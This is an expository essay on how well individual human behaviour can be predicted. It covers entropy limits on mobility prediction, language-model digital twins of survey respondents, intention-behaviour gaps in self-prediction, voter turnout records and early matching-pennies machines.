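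"Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility" measured the uncertainty in each phone user's movements as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice between 64 equally likely places has six. A typical user would have had an entropy of about six bits if they had moved at random among the places they visited. Taking account of how often and in what order they visited those places reduced it to 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing between 1.74 equally likely places.

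A result from information theory called Fano's inequality turns this number into a limit on accuracy. Suppose that the best possible guess is right with probability $\Pi$. Someone who hears that guess is still unsure whether it is right, and this uncertainty amounts to

$$H(\Pi)=-\Pi\log_2\Pi-(1-\Pi)\log_2(1-\Pi)$$

bits. If the guess is wrong, the person could be in any of the other $N-1$ places, which adds at most $\log_2(N-1)$ bits. The entropy $S$ therefore can't exceed the sum of the two parts:

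$$S\le H(\Pi)+(1-\Pi)\log_2(N-1)$$

When the guess is better than random, the right-hand side shrinks as $\Pi$ rises, so a given entropy sets a maximum for $\Pi$. For 0.8 bits and 64 places, the maximum is about 0.93. Song and colleagues found that most people had a maximum near this value and that nobody's was below 0.80. People who regularly traveled hundreds of kilometers were as predictable as those who stayed near home.

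The headline of Northeastern University's *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010) greatly overstates the result. The research predicted only which phone tower a person would be near, which is a small part of behavior, and 93% was an upper bound on accuracy that no algorithm had reached. The researchers also tried simply guessing the place where the person was most often found at that hour of the week, and this was right about 70% of the time.

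The bigger problem with the 93% figure is that a predictor can be right most of the time just by assuming that people stay where they are. If a man changes location three times a day, a predictor that always says he will be where he was an hour ago will be right for 21 of the 24 hours, or 87.5% of the time, but wrong about every move. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, found a similar pattern in location data from the phones of 604 participants in a Danish study, most of them students. With time steps and areas similar to those of the phone-tower study, the upper bound was 95.5%, but predicting no movement was already right 88.3% of the time. They argue that the bound approaches 100% as the time steps get shorter or the areas get larger, since hardly anyone leaves a large area within a minute.

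They then excluded the periods when people stayed put and asked only where each person would go next. The upper bound fell to 71%, and a simple model based on the person's current location was right 40% of the time. In *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016) analyzed data from the same Danish project and found similar upper bounds of 68% for the next place and 95% for the location 15 minutes later.

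The bounds are also uncertain. Researchers usually estimate entropy from how well a compression algorithm can shorten the list of locations, because a repetitive list compresses well. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) points out that this method tends to overestimate the entropy of short records, which makes the upper bound too low. Counting places that the person couldn't reach in time makes the bound too high. If only 10 of the 64 places are within reach, 0.8 bits of entropy gives a limit of about 90% instead of 93%. Cuttone and colleagues cite a study that made this kind of correction and put the limit at 81–85%.

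No one can check these estimates against the true limit, as Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *BER-PEF*. They partly address this by disturbing real location data by increasing amounts, which should make it harder to predict, and testing whether each method's estimate falls accordingly. Like irreducible error, the limit also depends on what the predictor knows. Even an exact 93% bound, calculated from past locations alone, would not apply to a predictor that also used the person's calendar.

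### Repetition, constraint and the time horizon

One person's repeated decisions, like the decisions of a group, are easier to predict in total than one at a time. If a woman has a 40% chance of going to the gym on any day, independently of the other days, nobody can confidently predict whether she will go next Tuesday. But over a year she will go about 146 times, give or take nine. Repetition also provides past cases from the same person, which tend to be more useful for prediction than facts about similar people.

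In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026) tested this with residents of Shenzhen, China. They asked GPT-5, a language model, to choose each person's next destination after 2 p.m. from a list of 100 places. It was right 5.6% of the time without any record of the previous days, and 18.5% of the time with six days of history. Adding the person's age, gender, occupation and income made no detectable difference overall. The model did use these facts, because its accuracy fell by 5.4 percentage points when the researchers replaced them with another person's. A week is a short record, and the scores depended heavily on which wrong answers were on the list, so they are weak evidence of the best accuracy possible. The comparison between history and demographic facts is more informative, and is consistent with the small gain that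 Park and colleagues got from demographic facts when predicting survey answers.

Constraints make behavior easier to predict by removing alternatives. In the phone-tower study, people were in their most usual place for that hour about 90% of the time at night, when most were presumably in bed. Regularity was lowest between noon and 1 p.m. and between 6 and 7 p.m., when people travel to lunch or go home. Song and colleagues found no significant drop at weekends, which suggests that employers don't impose most of this regularity. Habit and the need for sleep seem to limit people's movements much as a work timetable does.

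Predicting the near future is easier mainly because situations persist. If a person has an 88% chance of staying put each hour, however long they have been there, the chance that they haven't moved falls to 46% after six hours. But routine can make a later time easier to predict than an earlier one, so a prediction of where someone will be at 3 a.m. next Thursday may be more reliable than one for 6 p.m. today.

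For rare acts, a shorter horizon can make a positive prediction less reliable, because the prediction has to be right about when someone will act as well as who will. About 6.5% of people who leave a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. Spittal and colleagues calculate that warnings from an algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 20, twice what such algorithms typically achieve, would be correct 58% of the time for the year and 30% of the time for the four weeks.

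Single decisions often lack both repetition and constraint. Even in everyday travel, Cuttone and colleagues found that 20–25% of moves were to places the person had not yet visited during the study, and that people visited about 70% of their places only once. A method that chooses among a person's past locations will get all of those moves wrong, however much location data it has. Predicting when someone would go somewhere new was also difficult, with at most 41% accuracy. Predicting which new place they would visit would require other evidence, such as an invitation in the person's messages.

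## How closely can language models simulate a particular person?

Registers and phone records leave out most of what people say about themselves. Language models can use that material, such as interview transcripts or hundreds of survey answers. Researchers have used them to build digital twins, which are language models that receive detailed information about one real person and then answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin a "lossy representation" because no set of facts fully captures anyone. Several teams have measured how much information is lost.

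### Building and scoring a twin

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built twins of 2,058 Americans. Each participant spent nearly two and a half hours answering questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, and also took part in some classic experiments on biased judgment. The researchers then followed four steps:

1. They set aside each person's answers to 88 questions, which the twin would later have to predict.
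2. They turned the person's other answers into one long text, listing every question, the options and the option chosen.
3. They put this text into a language model's prompt, told the model to answer as that person, and asked it the 88 questions.
4. They compared the model's answers with the ones they had set aside. They also asked the person the same 88 questions again, to see how often people agree with themselves.

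The language model is the same for everyone. Only the text in the prompt changes, so a single model can serve as 2,058 twins.

On a yes-or-no question, a twin scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On a numerical scale, a near miss earns partial credit:

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{|\text{twin's answer}-\text{person's answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 83%. This scoring is generous because, if people choose all seven points equally often, random answers will average 62% and answering 4 every time will average 71%. The twins scored 71.7% over all the tasks, compared with 59.2% for random answers and 81.7% for the participants' own repeat answers.

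### What two hours of interview add

Park and colleagues used a stricter test, in which an answer to the General Social Survey counted only if it matched exactly. An AI interviewer talked with each of their 1,052 participants for about two hours, asking for their life story and their views on society. Participants then filled in surveys, and repeated them two weeks later. The researchers withheld the answers that the twin had to predict, and dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, which left 150. The revised version of November 2026, which uses the language model Claude Opus 5.5, gives these results:

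| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers | As a share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 95% |
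| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column explains the "85%" accuracy that the first version of the study, from 2024, became known for. People often misread this figure, which is a ratio. The twins reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Such ratios look impressive partly because always choosing the most common answer, with no knowledge of the person, already scores 75% on this measure. A more informative measure is how far a twin gets from that baseline toward people's own consistency. The twin with both kinds of information covers about two-thirds of that distance, which is still a substantial achievement. It gets about 41 of the 150 questions wrong, while the participants contradicted themselves on about 31.

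Some of the gain comes from looking up answers in the interviews. They contained the answer to about one in ten scored questions, and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. If someone mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. Much of each interview was redundant for predicting answers, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

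The fine-tuned model had an extra advantage because it was trained on other participants' answers to the questions it had to predict. This training raised a smaller language model's score from 69.0% to 75.2%. It helped little when the model was given only demographic facts about each person (62.2%), so the model needed both the personal detail and the examples. Decision trees, a much older method, reached 72.6% with demographic facts, survey answers and the same kind of training.

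Adding interviews and surveys did not significantly improve the twins' predictions of choices with money at stake. Participants played five economic games, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with only demographic facts were off by 0.27 on average, and those with interviews and surveys by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. People's own repeat choices differed by only 0.21, so their choices had some stable pattern that the two-hour interviews didn't reveal. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show the values people profess, but not how those values affect behavior when money or reputation is involved.

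The twins' choices also tended to be closer to those that would maximize earnings than real people's choices are. Toubia and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked about a vaccine with a 5% risk of death that protects against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of the participants refused it, compared with 4% of their twins.

Several members of Park's team have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behavior, but they designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

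### New questions for the same people

A language model's training data may include accounts of the well-known surveys and experiments that researchers use to test it. Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026), in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, therefore invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, some of which used unpublished material. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a certain job. The 1,784 people who took part answered the same questions as their digital twins, which were language models given each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

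The twins, which were language models given hundreds of a person's answers, averaged 74.8% accuracy, with partial credit for near misses. Random answers scored 62.9%. The language model scored 73.4% with no information about the person and 74.6% with only 14 demographic facts. The hundreds of other answers therefore added 0.2 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

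Peng and colleagues found that language-model twins given each person's full data distinguished between people better than twins given only demographic facts. For each outcome, they calculated the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones. It averaged 0.20 with the full data and 0.15 with demographic facts alone, and the best setting they tried reached 0.23. A correlation of 0.20 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.04. If both sets of answers follow a bell curve, a twin-based guess about which of two people gave the higher answer will be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

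Correlation can improve without accuracy improving, because it doesn't measure whether the answers are too high or too low overall. If two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7, digital twins that answer 3 and 5 put them in the right order, but are no more accurate than twins that answer 3 for both.

How researchers calculate a correlation also matters. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 for personality traits predicted from demographic facts alone, but this can't be compared directly with 0.20. As Peng and colleagues point out, Park's team compute correlations across questions for each person, not across people for each question. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a twin can do well on that measure by reproducing a typical personality. The demographic twins' trait scores were off by 0.65 points on a five-point scale,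 no better than assuming that everyone is average. Adding interviews and surveys reduced the error to 0.47.

The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers the same language model gave with no personal information than to the person's own answers. The new material also confirmed the concern about familiar experiments. People tend to stick with a preselected option, and the twins showed this effect strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in an unpublished one.

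In an earlier version of the paper, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared the twins with conventional machine-learning models, training one for each outcome on the same personal records plus other participants' answers to the question. These models needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, and stayed below 0.29 even with 650. The researchers doubted that correlations above 0.3 were realistic with this kind of data.

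A Dutch study, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It used people's survey answers from before 2023 to predict their later ones. One language model matched 47.8% of answers when given no personal information, and 53.1% when given a profile of the person and their most relevant earlier answers. The simulations were most accurate on questions where people mostly agree and least accurate on rare answers. Prediction contests on life outcomes had similarly failed on unusual cases.

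### Averages, stable differences and noise

A twin's score mixes knowledge of how people in general answer a question with knowledge of how this person differs from them. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separate the two by splitting every answer into parts:

$$\text{answer}=\text{question's average}+\text{stable deviation}+\text{noise}$$

A person's difference from the average combines a stable deviation, which would recur if they answered again, with noise, which changes between occasions. In this invented example, four people rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to move to another city for a better job.

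| Person | Answer | Question's average | Stable deviation | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 87 | 60 | +15 | +12 |
| Ben | 63 | 60 | +15 | −12 |
| Chloe | 57 | 60 | −15 | +12 |
| David | 33 | 60 | −15 | −12 |

Ben and Chloe gave nearly the same answer, although Ben is usually much more willing to move. A single answer can't reveal this, because it doesn't show how much of the deviation would recur. Asking many people twice can. If the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other, the correlation between people's first and second deviations equals the stable share of the variance, which is the average squared deviation:

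$$r=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{stable}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{stable}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}=\frac{15^2}{15^2+12^2}\approx 0.61$$

The example also shows why accuracy with partial credit is a poor guide. Predicting 60 for everyone is off by 15 points on average, for an accuracy of 85%. Predictions based on each person's exact stable deviation would be 75 for Ana and Ben and 45 for Chloe and David. These would be off by 12 points each time, for an accuracy of 88%. Using the stable deviations adds only three points of accuracy, but it raises the explained share of the differences between these people from 0 to 61%.

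Ahn and colleagues applied this split to 49 questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. Of the variance in people's deviations from the average, 61.2% was stable and 38.8% was noise. The next table compares several predictors by their squared correlation with the deviations, a lenient version of R² that doesn't penalize predictions for being consistently too high or too low.

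| Predictor | Share of deviation variance explained |
|---|---|
| The question's average for everyone | 0% |
| Digital twin | 5.3% |
| Regression on the same personal records, trained on other people's answers to the question | 15.4% |
| The person's own earlier answer | about 37% |
| Exact knowledge of the stable deviation | 61.2% |

A person's own earlier answer explains 37% of the variance in their later answer (the square of the retest correlation, about 0.61). This is well below the ceiling because the earlier answer contains noise too. The digital twin explained 5.3%, less than a tenth of the stable variance, so most of what it missed was not noise from people answering inconsistently.

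The regression explained nearly three times as much as the twin, so the records held much usable information that the twin failed to extract. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the twin had no examples of how other people's records relate to their answers on that question. This is an unusual form of learning error, because the language model has learned a great deal about people but not how this set of facts bears on this question. Examples of this kind probably account for much of the gain from fine-tuning in Park's study. When Peng and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model on participants' old answers and tested it on new questions, it recovered less of the stable, question-specific differences than it had before fine-tuning.

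In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer to each question for everyone was more accurate than using a language model to simulate each person (a "digital twin"). This baseline requires other people's answers, which aren't available for a completely new question. But a twin's accuracy, reported without the baseline, doesn't show whether its predictions reflect anything specific to the person it simulates. The mega-study's predictions did reflect some individual differences, since the share of variation they explained fell from 4.4% to practically nothing when Ahn and colleagues swapped them between participants.

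Having 500 of a person's answers helps so little because most of the stable variance is specific to individual questions. Of the 61.2 stable percentage points, 54.8 were question-specific and only 6.4 came from a general tendency to give high or low answers. Someone may be unusually strict about immigration and unusually relaxed about nuclear power, and a general description of the person won't reveal either unless it touches on those subjects. On ten questions about support for government policies, the twins recovered question-specific differences accounting for 13.4 percentage points of the variance. On 29 questions about other things, they recovered only 0.4 points, though people's answers were almost as stable.

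This may be why Park's twins did better than those in the mega-study. The General Social Survey covers religion, family and politics, which the interviews discussed at length, and some of the twins were also given the person's other answers to the same survey. Park's team also used a newer language model, although the mega-study found no benefit from replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5. The 5.3% comes from a small model released in 2025 and from questions largely about biases in judgment, so it shouldn't be read as a limit on what language models can do.

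### Is the noise random?

The measured test-retest ceiling of 61.2% severely limits predictors of stable traits. To predict answers to these questions with near certainty (an R² of about 0.96), a predictor would have to know everyone's stable deviations exactly and also explain about nine-tenths of the noise.

Ahn and colleagues write that no predictor can explain the noise, which they assume is unrelated to predictions. The assumption holds for their twins, which had no information about the day the person answered. It might not hold for a predictor that also had data on what changed in the person's life or state of mind between the two surveys.

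Park and colleagues describe retest consistency as a benchmark for aleatory uncertainty, the kind that would remain however much one knew. But a retest shows only that the same person gave different answers on different days. It can't distinguish a change caused by a headache from one caused by a truly random event in the brain, so variations that a person's traits don't explain aren't necessarily physically random.

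A single score for a person's overall mood would not help much unless the predictor also knew how mood affects each question. If a good mood simply made people answer everything higher, their average deviation would shift from one occasion to the next, but such shifts accounted for only 1.3 of the 38.8 points. The other 37.5 were specific to particular questions. A good mood might, for instance, raise a person's optimism about the economy while lowering their support for new regulations. Lapses of attention are even harder to account for, because a predictor who knows that a woman is distracted can expect her answer to be less reliable but cannot tell which wrong box she will tick.

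The studies don't say how far one could get with better measurements of mood and attention, because they didn't collect any.

### Models trained on behavioral experiments

Self-reports reveal little about choices with money at stake, so another approach is to train a language model on the choices themselves. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) presents Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur outperformed the models that psychologists had built for the individual tasks.

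Centaur's task is easier than a twin's in one respect. The data record each experiment trial by trial, so the model can predict a participant's next choice from their earlier choices in the same task. Those choices are direct evidence of the behavior being predicted, just as past locations are when predicting where someone will go. A twin usually has to predict a person's answer to a question they have never been asked.

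Much of the criticism of Centaur concerns what its success means. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads toward a unified model of behavior "sans cognition" and away from a theory of how the mind works. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating a model's ability to reproduce people's choices as evidence that it works as they do. A predictor can be accurate without resembling a mind, so neither objection shows that Centaur's forecasts are bad. But both are reasons to test it on unfamiliar tasks, where a model that has only learned the regularities of certain experiments would fail.

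Newer results suggest that language models fine-tuned on behavioral experiments can predict individuals poorly in new settings. Digital twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT, possibly because Centaur's underlying language model was older or because the questions were formatted differently from its training data. Ahn and colleagues tested Socrates, a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.6% of people's deviations from the average in those experiments, but only 0.7% in 40 new ones. A second version, trained by a different method, explained 1.8% in the new experiments, about the same as a small general-purpose model without such training.

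Park and colleagues propose adding observed behavior to what people say about themselves. They cite work in which a model used records of people's everyday computer use, collected with their consent, to predict their later behavior accurately and with well-calibrated confidence. Such records would capture habits that people forget or prefer not to mention in an interview. They would probably be most useful for predicting acts similar to past ones, and less useful for predicting first-time decisions.

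## How well do people predict their own actions?

A woman who has privately decided to leave her job knows something that isn't in her employment record and that she might not tell an interviewer. If outside predictors fail mainly because they lack such knowledge, people should predict their own actions much better than anyone else can. Psychologists have tested this by asking people what they will do and then checking whether they did it.

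### The gap between intending and doing

The intention-behavior gap is the difference between what people intend to do and what they do. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how strongly they intend to do something, such as exercise five times a week, and later recording what they did. Sheeran (2002), in *Intention—Behavior Relations*, combined ten earlier reviews covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behavior, for an R² of at most 0.28. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, reported a lower correlation of 0.42 across 465 studies, for an R² of at most 0.18.

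Part of this correlation reflects past behavior. Someone who already runs every morning will both intend to run and run, and anyone who knew of the habit could predict this without asking about intentions. In 239 of the studies, researchers took past behavior into account, and the correlation fell to 0.22. Intentions therefore accounted for only about 5% of the differences that past behavior had left unexplained.

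Correlations also can't show whether intentions cause behavior. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combines 47 experiments in which randomly chosen participants received a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but behavior by only 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group but outdid only about 64% in behavior. In another 15 experiments, the treatment barely changed intentions (0.07) but still shifted behavior by 0.20, so some of the 0.36 probably had other causes.

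In their review *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) attribute the gap between what people intend and what they do mainly to "inclined abstainers", who intend to change their behavior and then don't. Much less of the gap comes from people who act without having intended to.

### Why intentions fail

The simplest reason people fail to act as they predicted is that they forget. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a delay of only five seconds. When something else competed for their attention, 24% forgot. Nobody can foresee which evening a patient will forget her pills, but a pharmacist who sees how late she refills her prescriptions may have a better idea than she does of how often she forgets.

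Competing goals can also keep people from doing what they intend. In six of nine tests that Conner and Norman cite, intentions to exercise predicted exercise less well when they conflicted with the person's other goals. Some of these conflicts are hard to anticipate. A man who plans his diet just after lunch isn't hungry, and tends to underestimate how hungry he will be at ten in the evening. His wife, who has seen him at the fridge at that hour, may well predict his eating better than he does.

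An outsider with good records has the clearest advantage when habit is strong. According to Sheeran and Webb, a little experience with a behavior makes intentions more predictive because it makes them more stable. With a lot of experience, the behavior becomes automatic and intentions matter less, so how often a person has done something before predicts what they will do better than their resolution to change.

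Many intentions don't last. In one study, the correlation between intention and behavior was 0.60 for people whose intentions were relatively stable and 0.27 for people whose intentions were relatively unstable. Nobody can observe a change of mind before it happens, but a friend who has heard the same plan three years in a row has some reason to doubt it, which the planner may prefer to ignore.

Unforeseen obstacles also make it hard for people to predict their own actions. Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, asked Canadians to name something they hoped to do within three months and to rate how likely obstacles were to prevent it. Afterwards the same people rated the obstacles they had met. The average rating hardly changed, from 5.8 to 6.0 out of 10, so people as a group expected about the right amount of trouble. But the correlation between the two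 ratings was only about 0.23, so individuals were poor at predicting how much trouble they themselves would meet. An outsider would usually do no better, unless they controlled the obstacle, like a manager who has already scheduled a month of overtime.

### Optimism about one's own plans

People commonly underestimate how long a task will take them, even when they know that similar tasks have taken longer. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, and *Backward planning* notes that researchers have found it in personal, academic and work-related tasks. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. They made their predictions by imagining how the task would go, and paid little attention to how earlier tasks had gone. They also explained past delays in ways that made those delays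 seem irrelevant. For example, a student whose last essay was late because of a broken laptop may not allow time for a different problem with the next one.

Poon and colleagues measured this optimism in two studies. In one, they asked shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or garden project how likely they were to finish it within 30 days. The 130 shoppers they later reached had given an average probability of 92%, and 75% of them had finished. The other, a three-month telephone study, covered projects and leisure activities that people hadn't started or scheduled. Its 266 participants gave an average probability of 67%, but only 31% did what they had named. People over 40 were no more realistic than younger people.

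These forecasts look even worse when scored by R². The averages and correlations that Poon and colleagues report imply an R² of about −0.02 for the shoppers and −0.65 for the telephone sample, both worse than guessing the average outcome for everyone. But people who gave higher probabilities were more likely to finish. An outsider who knew from earlier cases how far to discount such forecasts could have reached an R² of about 0.13 for the shoppers and 0.08 for the telephone sample from the same answers.

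Asking people to think about obstacles before predicting their own behavior didn't make their predictions more realistic. Poon and colleagues conclude that people do consider obstacles but rely too much on how strongly they currently intend to act. For example, in an earlier experiment by two of them, Koehler and Poon, telling some participants that their help with a student's online survey was crucial made them more confident that they would take part but had little effect on whether they did. A reminder just before the survey began had little effect on predictions but a substantial effect on participation.

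### Judging others more accurately than oneself

People may predict others' actions better than their own partly because their own intentions distract them. *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) compared the two kinds of prediction for generous acts, and *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) gives the figures. Before a charity sale of daffodils, 83% of students predicted that they would buy one, and students estimated that 56% of their peers would, but 43% did. In a laboratory game in which players could cooperate with a partner or betray them, 84% said they would cooperate, and players expected 64% of others to. In fact, 61% cooperated.

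Of the students, 83% expected to buy a daffodil and 43% did, so at most 60% predicted their own behavior correctly. Predicting that nobody would buy one would have been right 57% of the time. Epley and Dunning traced part of the problem to people's reluctance to apply base rates to themselves, even though they used information about how often others act generously to predict someone else's behavior.

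People can also predict how a situation will affect others but miss its effect on themselves. Dunning describes a study in which students predicted whether they would help someone pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle. They put their own chance of helping at about 90%, whether they were alone or in a group of three, but expected other people's rate of helping to fall from 72% when alone to 50% in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, the actual rate fell from 50% to 23%. The students overestimated everyone's helpfulness, but their predictions for others came close to the size of the drop.

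In one of Dunning's voting studies, people's predictions of whether they would vote distinguished voters from nonvoters only slightly better than strangers' predictions did. People's own predictions had a correlation of 0.51 with what they did, compared with 0.48 for strangers who knew just five facts about a person's view of the election. Those who know a person well can be more accurate than the person, as when roommates and parents predicted how long a student's romance would last better than the student did.

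A psychologist argues in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010) that people know their own anxiety or optimism better than others do, while people close to them are better judges of outward behavior, such as how assertive they are. That would explain why introspection helps so little in predicting one's own actions. Not everyone is too optimistic about their own behavior, however. Among children at a summer school on Mallorca, those from countries such as Britain gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted, while those from countries such as Spain gave away about as many as they had predicted.

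### Voters against their own records

People's predictions about whether they will vote can be tested on a large scale because American states record who voted. *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (Rogers and Aida, 2013) compared 29,403 interviews from three elections with those records. The last three columns of the table show how much of the variation in turnout each kind of information explained, on a measure similar to R². All of the models also used age and gender.

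| Election | Turnout among people who said they would vote | Turnout among people who said they would not | Explained by self-prediction | Explained by past voting | Explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, 2008 | 87% | 55% | 4.0% | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| New Jersey, 2009 | 46% | 29% | 3.5% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Wisconsin recall, 2011 | 83% | 40% | 13.6% | 18.1% | 22.1% |

Past voting was a better predictor than people's own answers every time. In New Jersey, the people who gave a definite answer correctly predicted whether they would vote only 52% of the time. Predicting that none of them would vote would have been right 59% of the time. This was a hard case because the callers had chosen black and Hispanic citizens who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006, and began by saying they were calling to encourage people to vote.

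It is more surprising that so many people voted after saying they wouldn't. Campaigners or friends may have persuaded some of them. Others may have said no to get off the phone or to show what they thought of politicians, rather than as a sincere prediction. Asking people to recall their last vote before predicting the next one made no difference to the accuracy of their predictions, although 80% of them recalled it correctly. About 80% of predictions were right either way.

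Strangers can sometimes tell a firm intention from a polite yes. Rogers reports in *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote* that, among people who told campaign callers they would vote, those the callers rated "100% likely" to do so were twice as likely to vote as those rated unlikely. A second study linked the callers' accuracy to nonverbal signs of uncertainty and deception. Some people who state a wrong prediction therefore seem to have privately known better, and studies of stated predictions probably underestimate self-knowledge to that extent.

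### When self-predictions come true

People predict their own actions best when the plan is concrete and fits what they have done before. Of the hardware-store shoppers who said they were 100% certain to finish their project, 85% did. Among people who felt almost certain to vote in the 2008 election, 93.5% of those who had voted in both of the previous two general elections turned out, compared with 65% of those who had voted in neither. Even the higher rate falls short of near certainty, although most of the sample voted.

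People presumably predict their actions better when asked close to the act, because there is less time for them to change their minds or for something to come up. But the shoppers' higher completion rate can't be attributed to the shorter deadline alone, since they had also chosen their project and paid for the materials. Intentions can still predict behavior over a long interval if they remain stable. Conner and Norman cite a study in which intentions to eat healthily that had stayed the same over six months predicted changes in diet six years later.

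People can also make their predictions come true by using if-then plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions. These plans tie an action to a cue, as in "If I have finished breakfast on Monday, then I will go for a run." The cue reminds people to act when they can, so they are less likely to forget or miss the opportunity. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran reviewed the experiments in 2006 and found that such plans help people reach their goals. If-then plans change what people do, which makes their actions easier to predict for anyone who knows the plan.

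### A baseline for outside predictors

*Predicting Re-Employment* (2023), by van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, compared predictions of whether 1,158 people in Germany who had recently lost their jobs would find work within six months. Nearly 80% of the jobseekers expected to, and 48% were completely sure of it, but only about 53% did. A machine-learning model using administrative records was right for 64.7% of them, the jobseekers themselves for 63.0% and their caseworkers at the German employment agency for 59.7%, but these differences were not statistically significant. Finding work also depends on employers, so this was only partly a test of how well people predict their own behavior.

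The model's forecasts alone had an R² of 0.084, and the jobseekers' own forecasts had an R² of 0.076. Combining the two raised R² to 0.130, just as Dutch adults' stated intentions improved forecasts of births. The improvement means the jobseekers knew things that were missing from their records. Adding the caseworkers' opinions raised R² only to 0.140.

Self-reports therefore serve as a baseline for an outside predictor, who can ask for a person's own forecast and improve on it by correcting for optimism and adding the past behavior and base rates that the person neglected. In the studies so far, this has improved weak forecasts only slightly, partly because nobody could foresee the obstacles and changes of mind that came later. How much it could improve them with much richer records is unknown.

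## Can people make themselves unpredictable by trying to act at random?

Card players and penalty takers, unlike voters and jobseekers, have a strong reason to hide what they will do next, because an opponent who can predict them is more likely to beat them. In matching pennies, the simplest game of this kind, two players each secretly choose heads or tails and then reveal their choices. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ.

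Suppose that Maria wants the choices to differ and plays heads with probability $p$. If Tom knows this, he will always play the side she favors, and he will win with probability

$$\max(p,\,1-p)$$

If a player chooses heads 60% of the time, an opponent trying to guess her choices can win 60% of the rounds by always guessing heads. Only an even mix of heads and tails lowers his chance of winning to half. Her choices must also be independent of earlier rounds. A player who strictly alternates chooses heads half the time, but she loses every round once her opponent notices the pattern.

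Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* that if either player chooses between the two options at random with equal probability, the expected result is a draw whatever the other player does. Playing this way protects Maria from losing in the long run, but it keeps her from winning too. To do better than a draw, a player has to find a pattern in the opponent's choices and exploit it.

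### Two machines of the 1950s

David Hagelbarger of Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, built SEER, a machine that played matching pennies against people. In *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), he suggested that machines able to adjust to changing conditions might be useful to the telephone industry.

*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how SEER worked. SEER won a round when its choice matched its opponent's. Before each round, it classified the situation by whether it had won the round before last, whether it had then repeated or switched its choice, and whether it had won the last round. This gave eight situations, each with its own counter. After a round, the counter for that situation went up by one if repeating would have won and down by one if switching would have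 won. Each counter was limited to between −3 and +3, so old rounds soon lost their influence.

If a player tended to switch after losing twice in a row with the same choice, the counter for that situation fell below zero, and SEER started switching at the same moment as the player. SEER always followed the counter if it had won the last two times in that situation, followed it with a probability of three-quarters if it had won only one of them, and chose at random if it had lost both. Choosing at random limited its losses when a player had changed habits or worked out how the machine played.

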